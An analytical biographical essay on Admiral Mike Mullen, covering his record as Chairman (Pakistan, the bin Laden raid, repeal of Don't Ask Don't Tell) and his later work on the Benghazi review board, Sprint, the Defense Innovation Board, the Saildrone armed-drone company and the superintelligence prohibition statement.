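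In 2008 Mike McConnell, then director of national intelligence, told Obama that Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), Pakistan's military spy agency, was secretly helping the Afghan Taliban. McConnell had evidence that the ISI had also helped the Haqqani network, a militant group allied with the Taliban, bomb the Indian embassy in Kabul that July, killing 58 people. According to Woodward, McConnell explained that Pakistan's leaders expected the Americans to leave and feared that India would then gain influence in Afghanistan. If McConnell was right, Pakistan was acting on its view of its own interests, which Kayani's friendship with Mullen was unlikely to change.

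That friendship was tested in 2011, when the CIA traced bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, to a house in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff history, Mullen worked with special operations forces on the president's options. Obama could bomb the compound, fire a small missile from a drone or send commandos by helicopter, and he could involve Pakistan or keep the operation secret from it. Bombing would put no Americans at risk but might leave no proof that bin Laden was dead. A raid could provide proof but risked a battle with Pakistani forces.

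Mullen watched the commandos rehearse and supported the raid on bin Laden at the final meeting on 28 April. Cartwright preferred a drone strike, Biden advised waiting, and Gates supported the raid only the next day. Mullen's advice was good on this occasion. The commandos killed bin Laden, confirmed his identity and took away many documents, losing one helicopter. The operation ran under the CIA's authority, not Mullen's. Obama did not tell Pakistan in advance, and Mullen telephoned Kayani afterwards.

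On 22 September 2011, eight days before he left office, Mullen told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Haqqani network acted as a "veritable arm" of the ISI. He said the group had attacked the American embassy in Kabul that month with the agency's support. Kayani said the accusation was not based on facts. 24 News HD's *Mike Mullen admits US policy failures in Afghanistan* (2021) still identified Mullen by the "veritable arm" remark.

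Within days, American officials told reporters anonymously that Mullen had overstated the link between the ISI and the Haqqani network. They accepted that the ISI had contacts with the group and gave it some help, but doubted that it directed the group's attacks. The White House spokesman said that he would not have used the same language. The 2008 intelligence supports the claim that the ISI assisted the group, but the word "arm" suggests control, which is harder to show. Mullen did not renounce his work with Kayani, and told the senators that a difficult relationship was better than none. However, his own account of the embassy attack implied that nearly four years of that work had not achieved its main purpose.

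### Ending Don't Ask, Don't Tell

The 1993 law known as Don't Ask, Don't Tell allowed gay people to serve only if they hid their sexuality. As a ship's captain, Mullen had discharged sailors under the rules on homosexuality, and an adviser told Mills that losing good people this way came to bother him. Mullen expected that a new president might want to change the law, so he had a small team collect its history and the arguments the Pentagon and Congress had made over it, and he took the material home to read. The adviser dates this to about a year and a half before the 2008 election, but Mullen was not yet Chairman then, so the work probably began somewhat later.

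He also asked troops about the policy at meetings around the world. They seemed largely indifferent, which his staff took as a sign that young people in uniform were ready for a change. This is weak evidence, because a soldier might well keep quiet about it in front of the country's top officer. His private conversations were probably more useful. Gay veterans described what they had been through, and soldiers and Marines told him they had learned only after a deployment that a close comrade was gay and hadn't cared.

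Obama promised in January 2010 to end "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that barred gay people from serving openly. On 2 February Mullen told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "speaking for myself and myself only", that letting them serve openly "would be the right thing to do". He said he was troubled by a policy that made people "lie about who they are in order to defend their fellow citizens". He saw the issue as one of integrity, "theirs as individuals and ours as an institution".

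The argument moved the debate from sexuality to honesty, a value no officer could dismiss. Honesty alone did not justify letting gay people serve openly, since a complete ban on them would also have ended the official lying. Mullen's case also depended on open service not harming the force, and he told Mills he had wanted time to gather information on that.

Gates ordered a review, and about 115,000 service members answered its survey. The results, published on 30 November 2010, showed that about 70% expected repeal to have a positive, mixed or no effect on their unit's work, but 58% of Marines in combat units expected harm. General James Amos, the commandant of the Marine Corps, opposed repeal while the country was at war and warned that distraction could cost lives. The heads of the Army and Air Force also wanted to wait, while Admiral Roughead of the Navy supported the change.

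Congress passed the repeal of "don't ask, don't tell" in December 2010, and Obama signed it on the 22nd. The policy stayed in force until 60 days after the president, the secretary of defense and the Chairman had all certified that the services were ready. This gave Mullen a legal veto, which chairmen rarely have. After the services had trained their people, he signed the certification with Obama and Leon Panetta, Gates's successor, on 22 July 2011, and the policy ended on 20 September.

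The harm opponents predicted did not appear. The political scientist Aaron Belkin, a longtime advocate of repeal, studied the first year with colleagues including military academy teachers. They found no overall damage to readiness, unit cohesion, recruitment or morale. Amos's view is stronger evidence because he had expected trouble in his own service. Two months after the change, he said he was pleased with how it had gone.

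### Debt and new threats

After the 2008 recession, Mullen began calling the national debt the biggest threat to American security, arguing that a weak economy could not pay for a strong military. He and Gates cut costly or failing weapons programmes to free money for others. In 2010 he predicted that interest on the debt would reach about $600 billion in 2012, as much as a year's defence budget. Low interest rates kept the net cost to roughly $220 billion that year, and it did not overtake defence spending until 2024.

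His National Military Strategy of February 2011 described a "multi-nodal" world of shifting coalitions instead of "rigid security competition between opposing blocks". This description fitted the wars he had been advising on better than it fitted the rivalry with China and Russia that soon dominated American planning.

Gates decided to create US Cyber Command, which defends military computer networks and attacks those of adversaries. It began work in 2010 under Strategic Command, which also controlled the nuclear forces, and became a full combatant command in 2018.

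## What has he done since retiring, and how has he been involved with technology and AI?

After leaving the Navy, Mullen ran his own consulting company, MGM Consulting, and was a visiting professor at Princeton. By the end of 2012 he was again involved in a public argument, over the deaths of four Americans in Libya.

### The Benghazi review

Mullen was vice-chairman of the Accountability Review Board that investigated the 2012 attacks in Benghazi. On 11 September that year, militants attacked the American diplomatic compound and a nearby CIA annex, killing Ambassador Chris Stevens and three others. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton convened the board, as the law requires after a fatal attack on a diplomatic post. Thomas Pickering, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired it.

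In its December report, the board blamed "systemic failures" in the State Department for Benghazi's inadequate security. Pickering said the department had not given the post the people and equipment it needed. Mullen said that certain senior officials in its bureaus had "demonstrated a lack of leadership", PBS reported. The board also found that there had been no protest before the attack, which contradicted the administration's first public account. Mullen's experience mattered most to the finding that American forces could not have arrived in time to make a difference. Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee reached much the same conclusion in 2014.

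The board recommended no punishments. According to BuzzFeed News' *9 Takeaways From The Benghazi Report* (2012), it found that nobody had "willfully ignored his or her responsibilities". The State Department put four officials on leave and later gave them other jobs.

Republicans on the House Oversight Committee attacked the review in their own report in September 2013. Darrell Issa, the chairman, said the board "was not fully independent" and had left "an unacceptable lack of accountability". Pickering and Mullen both testified at a hearing on 19 September (U.S. House of Representatives, 2013). They said they had full access to people and documents and that nobody had steered them, but they accepted that the law setting up such boards had limited what their report covered.

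Some of the criticism was fair. The secretary of state appoints four of a board's five members, and Mullen had served alongside Clinton under Obama until a year before the attack. He acknowledged calling Clinton's chief of staff, Cheryl Mills, to warn her that an official the board had interviewed would probably do badly before Congress. An investigator should not do that for the department he is investigating. The board also attributed the failures to the bureaus, well below Clinton, and did not interview her. But it contradicted the administration about the protest, which it was unlikely to do if it wanted to protect the administration.

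### Speaking out in 2020

Mullen was reluctant to criticise Donald Trump in public until June 2020, when Trump was threatening to send federal troops into American cities during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. In an article for *The Atlantic* on 2 June, Mullen wrote that he was "sickened" by the way the National Guard and other forces had driven protesters away from the White House the night before. Trump had then walked to a damaged church and held up a Bible for the cameras, Air Force Times (2020) reported. Mullen was more worried that members of the military would be "co-opted for political purposes" in carrying out their orders.

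The moderator of CSIS's *The Role of the Military During Times of Civil Discord* pointed out to Mullen that it was the first time he had named the president in such a criticism. James Mattis and John Kelly, retired generals who had worked for Trump, soon spoke out too. PBS's *Ret. Admiral Mike Mullen* (2020) credits Mullen with starting the public conversation.

The article's account of why police cleared the area has not held up well. In 2021 the Interior Department's inspector general concluded that they did it so that contractors could put up a fence, not for Trump's walk. Mullen's worry about federal troops did not depend on this, although Trump never ordered active-duty forces into the protests.

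Mullen returned to the subject in December 2025, in Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Admiral Mike Mullen, USN (Ret.)* (2025). He criticised six Democrats for a video reminding troops that they need not follow unlawful orders. He agreed with what they said but thought the video took the military "right into the politics". His own article is open to a similar objection, since people listened to him because of his rank. But it is easier to defend because he was addressing civilian leaders about how they used the troops, not the troops themselves, as the Democrats were.

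### Teaching, company boards and Sprint

Mullen taught national security decision-making at Princeton and leadership at the Naval Academy, where he was still teaching in December 2025. He told the Aspen audience that he was about to fly to China to continue working on the problem of nuclear weapons. Many of the dates of his other posts come from biographies by Caltech and InVeris Training, which makes weapons-training simulators.

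| Organisation | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton University | Visiting professor | 2012–2018 |
| US Naval Academy | Teacher of leadership | Still teaching in December 2025 |
| General Motors | Director | 2013–2018 |
| Sprint | Director | 2013–2019 |
| Afiniti | Member of advisory board | From 2016 |
| Caltech | Trustee | Ended before InVeris's undated biography |
| Defense Innovation Board | Member | October 2022 – January 2025 |
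| Saildrone | Chairman of the board | From September 2023 |
| Bloomberg Philanthropies, Nikon | Board member | Current in InVeris's undated biography |

SoftBank, a Japanese technology and telecommunications group, took control of the American mobile phone company Sprint in July 2013 and came to own about 80% of it. Some members of Congress were worried about SoftBank's ties to Chinese telecommunications companies. Mullen's appointment to Sprint's board would meet one of the conditions the two companies had accepted to win government approval for the deal, according to the Benton Institute's *Former Joint Chiefs Chairman to Join Board of Sprint*.

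Sprint's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2014) confirms that Mullen was its "Security Director" under an agreement with the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense. According to Sprint's merger papers, SoftBank chose the security director, subject to the government's approval, and could not remove him as freely as its other directors. His job was to make sure Sprint complied with the security agreement. He also led the board's Government Security Committee.

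The arrangement gave the government someone it trusted inside a foreign-owned network. However, SoftBank nominated and Sprint paid the person responsible for holding them to their promises. The government's approval and the protection against removal reduced this conflict of interest but did not eliminate it.

### Afiniti and the Defense Innovation Board

In 2016 Mullen joined the advisory board of Afiniti, an AI company whose software predicts which call-centre agent is likely to deal best with a particular caller and connects the two. Advisory board members counsel a company without governing it, so the role gave him some contact with commercial AI but is little evidence of what he thought of it.

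Mullen was more directly involved in technology policy at the Pentagon. In October 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he was one of seven new members of the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outsiders who advise the Defense Department on emerging technology. The board's chairman, Michael Bloomberg, had considered Mullen as a running mate before deciding not to run for president in 2016.

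Much of the Defense Innovation Board's work was about why the Pentagon is slow to buy new technology. A July 2023 report dealt with the "valley of death", the gap in which a promising prototype runs out of money before the military orders it in quantity. Two reports followed in July 2024, one on incentives and one on working with allies. The board's *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation* (2025), which lists Mullen as a member, came out nine days before he left the board.

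Mullen chaired the Defense Innovation Board's incentives study. He said in Defense Writers Group's *Admiral (Ret.) Mike Mullen, Charles Phillips, Defense Innovation Board* (2024) that about half a dozen members had worked on it for four or five months. The board voted unanimously for its recommendations at a public meeting. GovCIO Media's *Defense Board Calls for Incentives to Faster Tech Adoption, Innovation* reports that Mullen called the Defense Department "very risk averse" at that meeting.

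The following month, Mullen (2024) made the argument to a wider audience in *Defense Department incentives need to change if the Mavericks are to survive*. He argued that officials who try something new get little reward if it works and little protection if it fails, so they stick with what they know. Low pay and a rigid 20-year career track drive away people with technical skills, and start-ups find the department a "remarkably challenging customer". He wanted each major command to write an innovation plan, and he wanted the department to create a career path for people who took sensible risks and to measure its workforce's "innovation readiness".

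The diagnosis fits his own career, which survived a serious mistake only because some senior officers were willing to overlook it. His remedies are vaguer, since he did not explain how anyone would measure innovation readiness or how a commander would tell a sensible risk from a reckless one. The Navy had found with the littoral combat ship that the second question matters a great deal when the risk is a class of warships.

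AI hardly appears in any of this, and Mullen's article does not mention it. He was the only board member at an April 2024 information session for the incentives study, and the Defense Innovation Board (2024) summary of the session stresses an "urgent need for AI adoption". But officials and academics also took part, and the summary does not attribute the point to anyone, so the quote is weak evidence of his view.

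His term ended when he resigned on 17 January 2025, three days after Bloomberg and three days before Trump's inauguration, according to Bertuca (2025) in *Bloomberg and others exit DOD advisory boards as Trump returns*. The departures were voluntary, according to Breaking Defense's *Despite high-profile exits, most Defense Business, Innovation Boards intact* (2025). He probably would not have stayed much longer anyway, because in April the new secretary of defense ended the service of members across the department's advisory committees (Department of Defense, *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members*, 2025).

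### Saildrone and the move to armed vessels

Mullen became chairman of Saildrone's board in September 2023. The Californian company, which Richard Jenkins founded in 2012, builds and operates uncrewed boats that run autonomously or by remote control. Many carry a sail, which helps them stay at sea for long periods. At the time, they mainly mapped the ocean and collected intelligence, and none had fired a missile.

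The company started with civilian customers, such as the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and became known to the Navy around 2020. Its boats joined Task Force 59, a Navy unit in Bahrain that was experimenting with uncrewed systems. Iranian forces tried to take some of them in August and September 2022, but the Navy got them back. In September 2023, ten more began working with the Navy's 4th Fleet, which covers the waters around Central and South America. Barrett (2026) reports in *US Navy, Saildrone to use unmanned systems in expanded counternarcotics role* that the Navy is now expanding their use against drug trafficking. Mullen is sceptical about how much such efforts can achieve. He told the Aspen audience that traffickers would find ways around almost any restriction as long as Americans wanted drugs, and that Washington was saying very little about that demand.

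Saildrone moved towards armed vessels in October 2025, when it partnered with Lockheed Martin, the world's largest defence contractor. Lockheed invested $50 million in the company late that year. In the summer of 2026, a Saildrone Surveyor fired two guided missiles during a naval exercise off Hawaii. The Surveyor is only 65 feet long, according to Szondy (2026), in *Sail-powered drone fires guided missiles in US Navy live-fire test*.

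The company's announcement, published by Seapower Magazine as *Saildrone and Lockheed Martin Demonstrate Missile Launch from Saildrone USV* (2026), calls this the first missile launch from one of its vessels. The boat worked with the strike group around the carrier USS *Theodore Roosevelt* and used data on a target representing a fast boat. The Navy's combat system was operated remotely, so the test did not demonstrate a boat choosing its own target. Saildrone called the test successful but did not say whether either missile hit.

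Axios' *Saildrone is building a 170-foot unmanned sub-hunter* describes the Spectre, a much larger vessel that Saildrone designed to hunt submarines, carry out surveillance and launch missiles. It can carry about 70 metric tons, including standard shipping containers, so the Navy could fit different equipment for different missions. Mullen has experience with this approach from the littoral combat ship, which Lockheed also helped to build. This time, encouragingly, Saildrone is paying for the first vessel itself. Sea trials are due in early 2027, so the Navy can watch it sail before deciding how many to buy.

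It is unclear how much of this Mullen was responsible for. Work on the Spectre began around the spring of 2024, some months after he became chairman, but Jenkins runs the company. The 2026 announcements quote Jenkins and do not mention Mullen, so it is unclear from them whether Mullen still chairs the board.

### The case for and against his defence work

Critics of retired officers joining defence companies worry that an officer who hopes for such a job may treat a future employer leniently while still in uniform. They also worry that, once retired, he may get the company meetings it would not have got on the merits of its product, and that when he gives public advice about defence, his audience may not know who is paying him.

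The first worry is weak in Mullen's case, because Saildrone was founded after he retired and he joined it 12 years after leaving the Navy. The second is harder to dismiss. Mullen said he wanted to help steer the company "to address the nation's defense needs", and Breaking Defense's *Mullen, former Joint Chiefs chairman, to lead board for unmanned tech firm* called his recruitment "a major win" for a business building its profile with the Navy. William Hilarides, a retired vice admiral who had led the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships, was already on the board.

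The third worry is the most serious. When Mullen led the study urging the Pentagon to adopt technology faster, he had recently become chairman of Saildrone, which sold technology to the Navy. The author note on his 2024 article mentions his Defense Innovation Board membership but not Saildrone. The article does not favour uncrewed boats, and there is no evidence that he broke any rule. But he was telling readers that start-ups had the most advanced technology and that the Pentagon was a difficult customer for them, and readers should have known that he had joined one.

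Jenkins defended hiring Mullen by saying that he understood what the Navy needed and what its adversaries could do, and was "not a great advocate of unmanned or any other technology specifically". That is a good quality in a chairman, if the description is accurate. A young company can easily build something impressive that no fleet has a use for, and Mullen spent years deciding which ships the Navy should pay for. The government may benefit too, because new suppliers give it an alternative to a few large contractors, though Saildrone's dependence on Lockheed's money and missiles weakens this argument somewhat.

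### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, published its short *Statement on Superintelligence* with Mullen among the signatories. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

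Both conditions have to hold, so neither public support nor a scientific consensus on safety would be enough alone to lift the prohibition. The statement does not specify who would judge scientific consensus, how to measure public support or how governments would enforce the ban. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The wording is stronger, since it asks for a prohibition first and makes safety a condition for lifting it.

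Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories at the launch and named Mullen and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to show how politically mixed they were. The total had passed 71,000 by July 2026. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Mullen first among the notable signatories, as a national security figure. The list also includes Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

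The institute published comments from many signatories but none from Mullen, and no explanation from him of why he signed has been found elsewhere. He did not mention AI at Aspen seven weeks later, although he included "technical threats" among his reasons for thinking this the most dangerous time of his life.

His signature is consistent with his work for Saildrone. The statement's preamble welcomes "innovative AI tools", and a boat that can steer itself and track ships is far from superintelligence. His signature is harder to reconcile with his 2024 article, which warned that adversaries would overtake the United States if the Pentagon did not adopt technology faster. A ban on American companies alone would carry the same danger, so anyone who holds both views needs a way to get China to stop too. The statement does not propose one, and Mullen has not said publicly how he would address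 the problem.
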